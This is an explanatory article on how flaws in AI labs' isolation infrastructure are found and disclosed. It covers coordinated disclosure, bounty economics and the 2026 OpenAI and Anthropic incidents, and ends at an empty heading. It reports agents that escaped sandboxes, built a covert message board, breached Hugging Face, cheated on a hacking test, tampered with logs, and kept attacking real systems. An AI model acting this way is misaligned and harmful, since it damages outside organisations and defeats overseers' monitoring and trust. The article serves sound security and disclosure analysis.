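# How security flaws in AI labs' sandboxes, weight protection and agent tools should be found and disclosed

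## What is isolation infrastructure, and how are security flaws normally reported?

Isolation infrastructure consists of the systems that keep an AI model, the files that make it up and the tools it can use within limits its developer has chosen. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and test them in closed environments, store the finished models where few people can copy them, and restrict what an AI agent can access when it works for someone.

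Like all software, these systems contain mistakes, and some are security flaws, or vulnerabilities. The CVE Program, which runs the international catalogue of publicly known flaws, defines a vulnerability in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker could use a vulnerability to read secret information, make unauthorized changes or stop a system from working.

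The software industry's routine for handling security flaws is called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, and the details become public after a fix or on an agreed date. This routine suits products that one company makes and many others install. Isolation infrastructure includes such products, but it also includes systems that no outsider ever sees, which the routine hardly covers.

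### Sandboxes, weights and agent tools

A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which code or a model runs without free access to other systems. Labs use sandboxes to measure how well a model can hack. The model gets a fictional company's network to break into and should be unable to reach anything beyond it. Anthropic asks partners who run such tests to block every outside connection by default except the one to the model's own programming interface, and to check this setup before each evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In October 2026, three US agencies gave similar advice in ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, described these as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing sandboxes during model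 tests.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers, away from the developer's filters and monitoring. A thief could get to the weights by taking over the account of an engineer who has access to them, but would then need to move a very large file out of the developer's network. To make both steps harder, Anthropic reports that it cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic unless someone has allowed it.

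An agent tool environment consists of the programs, files, accounts and network connections that an AI agent may use. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an agent as a system that typically combines at least one generative model with "scaffolding" software, which gives the model tools to act with. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote the document with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A common example of an agent is a coding assistant, which may read and edit the files of one project and run commands there, but should not be able to open the programmer's email or the company's payroll.

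These systems overlap in practice. An agent's tools often run inside a sandbox, and a flaw in the sandbox matters far more if the machine outside can read model weights. Labs therefore try to keep the systems separate. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the tests it covers ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems.

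### Layers with different owners

No lab writes all of this itself. A cloud host may own the physical machines and the software that divides them among customers. Suppliers (outside companies or volunteer projects) provide programs that run on top of that and do standard jobs, such as fetching software components or isolating processes from one another. The lab adds its own code for network rules, access lists and monitoring. Sometimes an outside evaluation firm builds and runs the test environment.

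The incidents of 2026 involved all of these layers. OpenAI (2026) ran its tests in its own environment but let models install software packages through a supplier's program, and the models got out through a flaw in that program. Anthropic's tests ran in an environment belonging to an evaluation partner, Irregular, where a faulty setting that neither company knew about had left the internet reachable. Fortune (2026) reported that a customer of Modal, a cloud host, had left an unsecured entry point open in code running on Modal's platform, and that the platform itself was not breached.

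Ownership decides who can repair what. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, separates five roles. The finder discovers the flaw and the reporter passes it on, though one person often does both. The vendor makes the product and writes the repair, and the deployer runs the product and installs the repair. A coordinator may mediate between them when a case involves several companies or communication breaks down.

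A lab can hold any of these roles, sometimes several at once. It is the vendor of its own sandbox code, the deployer of its suppliers' programs, and the finder when its testers or models find a flaw in one of those programs. As a stopgap, a deployer can cut a network connection, switch off a feature or move to a different product, but it usually cannot correct the supplier's code. This is why OpenAI had to report the flaw in the package program to the vendor and wait for a patch. With open-source software, a lab may patch its own copy, but everyone else who uses the program stays exposed until its maintainers adopt the change.

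Some isolation failures involve no defective product. Anthropic distinguishes sandbox escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox to reach systems that should be closed to it, from sandbox misconfigurations, in which someone has set up a working sandbox incorrectly. The CVE rules make a similar distinction. An insecure default setting should normally count as a vulnerability, but an authorised user's change to a default setting normally should not if its effect is well documented or commonly understood. So if a lab opens a connection by mistake, only the lab has anything to fix, but if the product ships with the connection open, the supplier has to change the product.

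### Installed products, hosted services and internal systems

Who can look for a flaw, and who must act once there is a fix, depends also on where the software runs.

| Kind of system | Who can inspect it | Who writes the fix | Who must act to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed product, such as a coding agent on a laptop or a supplier's package server | Anyone with a copy, within the licence and the law | The vendor | Every customer, by updating |
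| Hosted service, such as a chatbot or a rented cloud sandbox | The vendor's staff; outsiders only by probing it from a user's side | The vendor | The vendor, once for all customers |
| Internal system, such as a training cluster or a lab's own test sandbox | The lab's staff and partners it invites in | The lab for its own code, a supplier for the parts it supplied | The lab |

Public identifiers are most obviously useful for installed products. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier with a short record, and it lets thousands of customers check whether they have the affected version.

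When a flaw is in a hosted service, the vendor can quickly fix it for every customer, and customers may have nothing to install. The flaw can still receive a CVE identifier. The organisations that issue these identifiers must not reject a flaw solely because it is in a cloud service or an AI system. They should publish the flaw and assign an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the vendor needs to act or reassess their risk. They add a special tag to the record when every affected product is only available as a fully hosted service.

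Flaws in internal systems mostly fall outside the CVE catalogue. Under the CVE rules, issuers should not assign identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, such as a sandbox a lab built for its own use. A lab can find and fix a flaw in such a sandbox without anyone outside hearing of it. But if a component is publicly available, its flaws can receive identifiers even when a lab runs it internally. OpenAI ran its package program, JFrog's Artifactory, on its internal network, but JFrog also sells Artifactory to other companies, so the flaws went through the public process. Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for the repaired version list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI.

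One AI product can also belong to two of these categories. A coding agent, for example, may be a program on the customer's laptop that sends requests to a model on the lab's servers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report problems in AI systems, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which users reach through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that a useful report has to name the version and the access route as well as the model. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model, or leave the other details to a free-text box.

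### The steps of a coordinated disclosure

Suppose a researcher is testing a sandbox that a supplier sells to several labs, and notices that code inside the sandbox can read files outside it. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) sets out what should happen next. CISA wrote the guide with the NSA and the cyber security centres of Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

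The vendor should already have published a policy that tells researchers which systems they may test, which methods are forbidden (such as planting malware or deleting data) and where to send a report. The policy should include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith. A vendor that accepts reports without paying for them runs a vulnerability disclosure programme, while one that has a standing offer to pay for valid reports runs a bug bounty.

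If the vendor did not know about the flaw the researcher has found, it is a zero-day. The agencies want the researcher to exploit the flaw only as far as needed to confirm it exists, which in this case might mean reading one harmless test file and stopping.

The researcher then reports the flaw privately. The report contains at least a summary of the problem or a proof of concept (a small demonstration that the flaw is real), and ideally an estimate of the impact. The researcher can send it by email, through a web form or through a coordinator such as CISA, and the agencies advise vendors to consider accepting anonymous reports. The parties then observe an embargo, a period in which those who know of the flaw agree not to publish it. People disagree about how long an embargo should last, but the agencies warn that a long one gives someone hostile more time to find the same flaw independently,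 which researchers call rediscovery, and that each additional person who knows of the flaw may leak it.

The vendor should acknowledge the report within a stated time; the guide suggests two or three business days. Its staff then try to confirm the finding, usually by reproducing it on their own machines. The agencies advise against handling reports through ordinary customer support, where a report may go unread or its contents may leak. CERT/CC notes that if several companies receive the report, each may need to validate it separately.

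Once the flaw is confirmed, the vendor rates its severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). This gives a score from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow. CISA also recommends a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which sorts flaws by how urgently a particular organisation needs to act. For example, a file-reading flaw with a middling CVSS score may be a minor nuisance to a web designer but an emergency for a lab that uses the same program to hold an unreleased model. The vendor should not lower its rating by assuming that customers have other defences in place.

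Someone then has to write a fix, which may be a code patch, a changed setting or an extra control. The agencies suggest that the vendor show it to the researcher, who is well placed to tell whether it works. They also want developers to search for other flaws of the same type and to release the fix on the policy's timetable, even if no regular update is due. Some vendors release a "silent fix", leaving the flaw out of the release notes. The agencies warn against this because customers are much less likely to install an update when they don't know that it closes a security hole.

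The CVE identifier comes from a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation authorised to issue identifiers for a defined range of products. The authority whose range best fits the product, often the vendor itself, has the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the next level up in the programme decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another authority to assign an identifier. If several products are vulnerable because of the same faulty code, they share a single identifier. If a vendor that is an authority finds the flaw in a component from further up its supply chain, and the component's maker is also an authority, the vendor must notify the maker and give it the first chance to assign.

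Finally, the vendor publishes an advisory, which customers should be able to read without logging in. It describes the flaw, its cause, the affected versions, the fix and any known attacks. It also gives the severity score and CVE number, and credits the researcher if they agree. The CVE record must appear within 72 hours after the CVE number becomes public.

CERT/CC counts deployment as one more phase after publication. For an installed product, the fix protects users only once it is deployed. Until a lab updates its copy of the sandbox program, that copy stays vulnerable to a flaw that is already public. The vendor of a hosted service can deploy the fix first and publish afterwards.

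### How an isolation flaw differs from a jailbreak

An isolation flaw is a weakness in the software or settings that determine what a model can reach, and it would be there whichever model ran inside. People often confuse isolation flaws with jailbreaks, perhaps because both end with an AI system doing something its developer meant to prevent. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model gives an answer its training or filters should have blocked, so the failure is in the model's behaviour or in the filters around it.

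Labs test a model's hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off or reduced, because they want to measure its full capability. This leaves little to jailbreak, so safety depends largely on containment. Anthropic likewise considers its own tests safe only if the environment contains the model. Conversely, a chatbot with no tools or network access can be jailbroken without any isolation boundary failing.

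A vendor can often fix an isolation flaw with a specific change to code or settings, then check that the flaw is gone. A lab responds to a jailbreak by retraining the model or adjusting its filters, which makes that trick less likely to work but seldom rules out a reworded version. Under the CVE rules, getting past a detection technique that everyone knows to be imperfect should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. This probably keeps many jailbreaks out of the CVE catalogue.

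Labs therefore receive the two kinds of report through different channels. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that OpenAI uses one form for security vulnerabilities and another for objectionable content, while Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme. Developers often have two or three reporting addresses, and even experienced researchers struggle to choose among them. The study uses the broader word "flaw" for any condition that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, which covers both jailbreaks and isolation failures.

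The line is hardest to draw for agents. Suppose an agent reads a web page where someone has hidden instructions, follows them and deletes a folder. If the tool environment was supposed to keep the agent out of that folder, the environment has an isolation flaw that its maker can patch. If the user had given the agent access to the folder, no isolation boundary failed, and the model followed instructions from the wrong person. Better training may make that rarer, but giving the agent less access is a surer remedy, and that decision may fall to the tool's maker, the customer or both.

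## What happened when isolation failed at AI labs in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's models got out through a zero-day in Artifactory, JFrog's package-management software, so OpenAI had a flaw to report to JFrog, whose other customers were running the same faulty code. Anthropic's models got out through a connection that a misconfiguration had left open, so the company had no vendor to warn, only its evaluation partner and the organisations its models had attacked.

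OpenAI's technical report of August 26 dates many of the events in its case to the minute, and readers can check some of them against JFrog's release notes.

### Warnings in May and June

Many of OpenAI's training and test runs were supposed to keep models off the internet, but Artifactory could go online to fetch packages for them. Many agents shared one Artifactory login, and on May 12 an agent used it to leave a note asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they ended up using Artifactory as a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had planned. By May 26 agents had also reached the internet through a request-forgery flaw in Artifactory, which let them make the server send requests on their behalf.

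Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's account mentions no earlier sighting by staff. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled its next security incident, on July 5, did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant.

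On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, gained administrator rights over Artifactory through a faulty check on access tokens. Another warning came the next day, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

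OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is meant to produce traffic that looks like hacking, so staff can easily mistake a real breach for part of the test. The responders had correctly identified where the alert came from, and that may have reassured them. OpenAI also writes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it can take expertise from several teams. It is now working out which team should decide.

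The agents kept their administrator rights for another week. Their heavy use of Artifactory brought it down late on July 4. Responders investigating the outage on July 5 found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the program. OpenAI opened a security incident, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

### The first report to JFrog and the restart

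OpenAI told JFrog about the token flaw on July 6, one day after OpenAI's responders found the break-in and ten days after agents first used the flaw. By then, OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the vulnerable functions, withdrawn the shared login from new runs and limited the kinds of requests agents could send. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

OpenAI's report to JFrog was quick, but it may not have been complete. OpenAI mentions only the token flaw in connection with July 6. It does not say when it told JFrog about the request-forgery flaw that agents had used in May, although its staff had seen the resulting internet access at the time. If nobody recognised that a flaw in a supplier's product had caused that access, JFrog had no chance to repair the flaw for the six weeks before the first report, and every other company running the same version stayed exposed.

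OpenAI also restarted its tests on July 7, before the vendor, JFrog, released its fix for the token flaw on July 15. The tests relied on OpenAI's own workarounds, which covered the problems OpenAI knew about. A few minutes after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached a public website through Artifactory again, this time using a flaw that OpenAI describes as separate and previously unknown. Later that day they set up a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

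The agents were looking for answers to the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Waiting for JFrog's patch would probably not have prevented any of this, because the July 15 patch fixed the token flaw and the agents left by another route. Cutting Artifactory off from the cyber evaluations would have closed both routes and any others through Artifactory. OpenAI did that on July 20, when it removed Artifactory from the research system. If the leaders in charge on July 5 had known about the May internet access, they would have had a much stronger reason to do it then.

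OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but staff had received an alert on June 27 and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and this change seems at least as important as the new monitoring. The company is also writing rules on who may stop a run and who coordinates notice to outsiders.

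### Two companies investigate one intrusion

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems, contained it and published a first account on July 16. Willison notes that it could tell an AI agent had carried out the attack but did not yet know which model was behind it. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

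On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Apparently neither company suspected that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack.

Just after noon UTC on July 19, OpenAI received a monitoring alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory, which led it to stop the tests. Responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, before they had found any link to Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own incident, and that it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement the next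 day.

Each company held part of the evidence. OpenAI had the stolen credentials, while Hugging Face had the server address and knew which credentials the attacker had taken. OpenAI would probably have called about the credentials anyway, but Hugging Face could recognise them at once because it had thoroughly investigated its own side of the incident.

The Decoder put the time between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation at a week or more, but it was much longer according to OpenAI's later account. Agents first got out through Artifactory on May 26, nearly eight weeks before July 20. On that same day, in an unrelated run with controlled internet access, agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials to write to the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion, but agents were misusing an outside company's accounts in the same week that OpenAI's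 staff first saw something wrong.

In a July 28 update, OpenAI reported that agents in the Hugging Face incident had used four accounts on four other services, and that a few more accounts had been used in other evaluations. It was notifying the owners of those services directly. The technical report still calls one of the services only "Organization 1". OpenAI found no evidence of harm there beyond the use of a single customer's account, which may explain why it left out the name.

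### Which flaws JFrog fixed, and when

JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, the release notes for customers who run their own copies, shows that the fix for the token flaw came out on July 15, nine days after OpenAI reported it on July 6. The three weeks between that report and JFrog's announcement on July 27 are not a good measure of JFrog's response time, because they combine the report of one flaw with the repair of others.

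| Type of flaw | Agents first used it | OpenAI told JFrog | JFrog released a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty check on access tokens | June 26 | July 6 | July 15 |
| Request forgery that opened the internet from July 8 | July 8 | By July 21 | CVE not identified |
| Unsafe handling of stored container images | July 9 | No date published | August 12 |
| Unsafe processing of package data | July 13 | No date published | July 27 |

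The dates for the token flaw and the package-data flaw depend on matching OpenAI's descriptions to JFrog's. The descriptions are close in both cases, but only for the container-image flaw does OpenAI give the CVE number.

The most important flaw, which gave OpenAI's models internet access from July 8, cannot be matched to a specific entry in JFrog's release notes. Three of the flaws fixed on July 27 are request forgeries, and JFrog fixed more of that type in August. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says the company has released a fix for the zero-days that gave the models this access and points customers to the July 27 version, but it does not say which entries in the release notes it means. Any figure for how long this flaw took to fix would therefore be a guess.

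The July 27 release notes now list nine CVEs, one more than Willison counted, and JFrog rated five of them high and four medium. JFrog published 13 advisories that day, and the other four covered flaws that earlier versions had already fixed, including the token flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65616* (2026) indicates that JFrog reserved the token flaw's number on July 22, a week after shipping the fix. The number now appears beside the July 15 version in the release notes, so JFrog must have added it later. Artifactory customers could therefore install the fix 12 days before they could look up the flaw by its CVE.

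OpenAI kept to the embargo. On July 21 it disclosed a zero-day in a program for fetching packages but did not name the product. It first named Artifactory on July 28, the day after JFrog's announcement. Withholding the name kept attackers from knowing exactly where to look, but it also kept Artifactory's other users, including any rival labs, from knowing that the flaw was in software they used. This raises the question of whether those labs should have been warned privately.

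JFrog wrote in an August 5 update that OpenAI had every patch in place within two days of the first security event, but the public dates do not support this. JFrog may have meant the outage that began on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory within two days of that outage, but with its own workarounds instead of a patch, and agents later used at least three more unknown flaws in the program. If JFrog meant the alert of July 19, OpenAI responded the next day by removing Artifactory from the research system. OpenAI helped test JFrog's patches, so it may have had repaired versions before other customers. But JFrog had not yet fixed the container-image flaw for its customers when it posted the update. It did so a week later, 34 days after agents first used the flaw.

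JFrog argues more broadly that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. Speed mattered to its other customers, since anyone with similar models might find the same flaws. But a faster patch for the token flaw would have changed little for OpenAI, because the agents found the next flaw within about a day of the restart, and JFrog could not have repaired that one before anyone reported it.

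### What OpenAI published, and what outsiders could check

OpenAI's brief statement of July 21 credited its own security team with discovering the activity internally and Hugging Face's team with stopping it on their side. It did not mention the sightings in May and June. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation and argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

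Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more details, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on. By July 29, Hugging Face had published the first full account, a 23-page post-mortem with contributions from OpenAI, while Fortune described OpenAI's own update as seven bullet points. OpenAI presented a reconstruction at the Black Hat security conference in early August and released its technical report on August 26, 36 days after its first statement.

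Some of that delay was reasonable. OpenAI was still working out what its agents had done, and details of the flaws could have helped attackers while JFrog and Hugging Face were making repairs. These reasons apply less well to the late-May sighting and the June 27 decision to let the run continue, because nobody could have used either in an attack. Perhaps OpenAI had not yet pieced these events together in July. But readers of its early statements would have thought mainly of models clever enough to defeat a sealed environment, without learning until the August account that people had noticed twice and had not stopped them.

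Two outside organisations have examined part of the case. METR evaluates AI models independently, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. They state that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those noted in their report.

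They found large-scale cooperation among agents. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the work a day later, put the number involved between July 7 and July 13 at about 1,200, all running in separate sandboxes. The agents worked out a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs.

The investigation confirmed what the models did, but it was not designed to establish how OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings. Wijk and colleagues list June 26 to July 13 as the dates in scope, and Greenblatt says OpenAI defined the incident as running from July 7 to July 13. The sighting in May falls outside both ranges, as do all the notices and announcements from July 16 onwards. OpenAI is therefore still the main source on who inside the company knew what, and on when it told others. JFrog's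 release dates and Hugging Face's statements confirm only parts of its account. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its processes shaped the response. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and the decisions of May and June would be an obvious subject for one.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's first statement prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests within two days. On July 23 Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 evaluation runs for models that had reached the internet from environments that should have been closed. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after seeing runs in which its model Claude might have gone online, and by July 24 it had identified three incidents.

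The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines to find a hidden piece of information, and took place in or around an environment built by Anthropic's partner, Irregular. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, it did have access. Claude came across real systems and attacked them with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

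In the most serious incident, four runs attacked the same company, whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

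Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had received false information about where they were. That seems a fair explanation of how the models got out, but it explains less of what they did next. In the four runs against one company, the model eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. Another model went to lengths to publish the package that Anthropic itself judges less than ideal.

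The earliest incident happened in April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked the connections before the tests, monitored the runs, or read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. Once someone looked for internet access, finding all three incidents took about a day. The companies seem to have missed them earlier because both believed the environment was closed and so had no particular reason to check.

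Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday, July 27, three days after identifying the incidents, and published its findings on July 30. By then it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was still trying to reach the third. A lab that runs such tests cannot rely on the affected organisations to report an intrusion. Hugging Face had detected its intruder without help, but these organisations might never have learned of theirs if Anthropic had not gone back through its transcripts.

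Anthropic also began talks with METR about an outside review with access to all the transcripts, and urged other labs to search their own records. Its experience suggests that labs can usefully warn each other without sharing dangerous details. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI told other labs that models had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated test, but did not name the faulty product or explain how the flaw worked. This was enough for Anthropic to find a quite different failure of its own.

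## Do bug bounties find serious flaws, and what do AI labs reward?

JFrog learned of the flaws in Artifactory from OpenAI, after agents had used them. Companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to look for flaws, so that they hear about them earlier. The research suggests that bounties find serious flaws in widely used products at a low price. AI labs now run them too, but the terms suit a chatbot or a coding agent much better than the systems that hold a model during a test. When a supplier has to fix the flaw, Anthropic offers the finder only $100, at its discretion.

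### What browser makers got for their money

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 rewards for Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 rewards for Firefox, or $3,000 each. The rewarded reports accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories over the period and 24% of those in Firefox's. Those are large shares to come from outsiders, given that both companies had their own security teams.

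The rewards cost an average of $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 for one engineer on a browser security team. According to Network Computing, the researchers found that bounties were 2 to 100 times as cost-effective as hiring people to do the same work. That comparison apparently leaves out the wages of the staff who read the reports, which matter much more now that anyone can produce a convincing report in minutes.

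Firefox had far more critical flaws than Chrome, which Finifter and colleagues attribute to how the two browsers were built. Chrome already ran web pages inside a sandbox, so a flaw in the page-handling code usually gave an attacker less access. A bounty can help a company find weaknesses in its isolation, but it can't make up for having little isolation.

Early results may also overstate how many flaws a bounty programme will keep finding. Maillart and colleagues argue in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) that a researcher's chance of finding one more flaw in the same programme falls quickly, and that rewards seldom rise fast enough to compensate. Researchers therefore have reason to move to newly launched programmes, where easily found flaws remain. If this is right, a lab that opens a bounty should expect a rush of reports and then a decline, and shouldn't take the decline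 as proof that its systems have become safe.

Kiran Sridhar's Stanford thesis, *Hacking for Good*, found that new bug bounty programmes take reports away from existing ones, but could not confirm that programmes receive fewer reports as they age. Sridhar's later article with a co-author reached different conclusions on both questions.

### Does higher pay bring more flaws?

That article, *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), used records from HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others and where Ng worked. Simply comparing high-paying programmes with low-paying ones would mislead, because a company with unusual products may both pay more and have more flaws to find. Sridhar's thesis dealt with this by using instrumental variables, a statistical method that uses only the differences in pay that are unrelated to such other causes.

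The resulting price elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median, so a company that raises its rewards by 10% can expect only 1% to 2% more reports. If the same elasticity held for large changes, doubling every reward would bring about 7% to 15% more.

Google's experience was more encouraging. In July 2024 it raised the rewards in its main bounty programme by up to 200%, after more than ten years with little change. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the flaws that researchers reported before and after. Most of the authors work at Google, and they had access to its internal records of 957 vulnerabilities reported by 487 researchers over two years, and of another 367 from Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same. They counted each flaw once, however many people had reported it, and left out anything that Google's engineers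 had not classed as a vulnerability.

Researchers found more high-value flaws after the increase. Some of the finds came from experienced researchers who had turned to more valuable targets, and others from skilled newcomers.

The two results are compatible because Sridhar and Ng estimated how pay affects the number of reports across many companies, whereas Google raised its top rewards the most and received more reports of the flaws it most wanted to find. But Wang and colleagues note that no other large programme raised its rewards in that period. Google may have drawn some of its new finders away from other companies, and if every lab raised its rewards at once, each would probably gain less. Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, which makes the effect of the July increase harder to isolate. As a check, Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis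 without cloud flaws.

A lab with a fixed budget should raise the reward for a proven sandbox escape or a route to model weights, and leave its other rewards unchanged.

### What a finder can expect to earn

A researcher can expect to earn less than the advertised reward. Suppose a lab offers $10,000 for a certain type of flaw. A researcher has noticed something odd and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is a valid flaw and, if it is, a 50% chance of being the first to report it. The expected payment is $10,000 × 0.3 × 0.5, or $1,500. If the work takes 60 hours, that comes to $25 an hour, with an 85% chance of getting nothing.

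Programmes commonly pay only the first person to report a flaw. Anthropic, for instance, rewards the first report it can fully reproduce, and pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Finifter and colleagues found that hunting for browser flaws did not usually pay as well as a full-time job, and that most people who earned a reward earned only one.

In this example the lab could double the researcher's expected pay by raising the reward to $20,000, or by publishing rules clear enough to raise the chance that a report is valid from 30% to 60%. A researcher who knows what counts can drop a hopeless lead early. With a $100 reward, the same 60 hours would earn 25 cents an hour on average, so nobody would look for such flaws for the money.

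### What 264 AI companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Woods and Li (2025), is the broadest survey of the industry's rules. They looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies that build AI products and read the 168 documents they found. They found no channel for reporting a vulnerability, not even an email address, at 36% of the companies. Another 40% run a bounty, 16% take reports without paying, and the rest give only a contact.

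Only 18% of the companies mention AI risks in their policies. Among companies that make their own large models, 48% mention AI and only 8% have no reporting channel. Data-science and machine-learning platforms are the least likely to have a channel, and 68% of them have none. Some of these firms supply the tools that others use to build and run models, so a researcher who finds a flaw there may have nobody to report it to.

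A policy that never mentions AI may still cover flaws in AI products. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has such a policy and has fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through its agent. But researchers can't tell beforehand whether a report like that will qualify. The rules of private bounties and the results of companies' own testing were also unavailable to the study.

Among the policies that do discuss AI, Piao and colleagues counted how often companies accept or exclude each type of report:

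| Type of report | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's authority | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Damage to the integrity of a system | 5 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that a model follows) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
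| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Companies are most willing to accept reports that someone has crossed a boundary any computer system would have, and least willing to accept reports that a model has produced bad text. Their reasons for excluding reports fit this pattern. Meta excludes problems that can't be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI excludes those it can't fix directly. An isolation flaw can usually be reproduced consistently and fixed directly, so labs have no obvious reason in principle to exclude one from a bounty. One of the policies even invites reports of flaws that "potentially break out of sandboxed interpreters".

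The counts are small, though. Supply-chain flaws come up only five times, in an industry where several labs may use the same supplier's software.

Reward amounts were public for 33 of the bounty programs that accept AI flaws. Twenty of these pay the same for an AI flaw as for any other flaw of the same severity. Nine pay more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws, often because they class their AI products as core assets, and four pay less. No company's top reward for an AI flaw was higher than its top reward for a conventional one.

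These policies change fast. The researchers found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025. In the first, Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. At the time of the study, OpenAI sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing, but it has since started to pay for some AI issues.

### The terms at the largest labs

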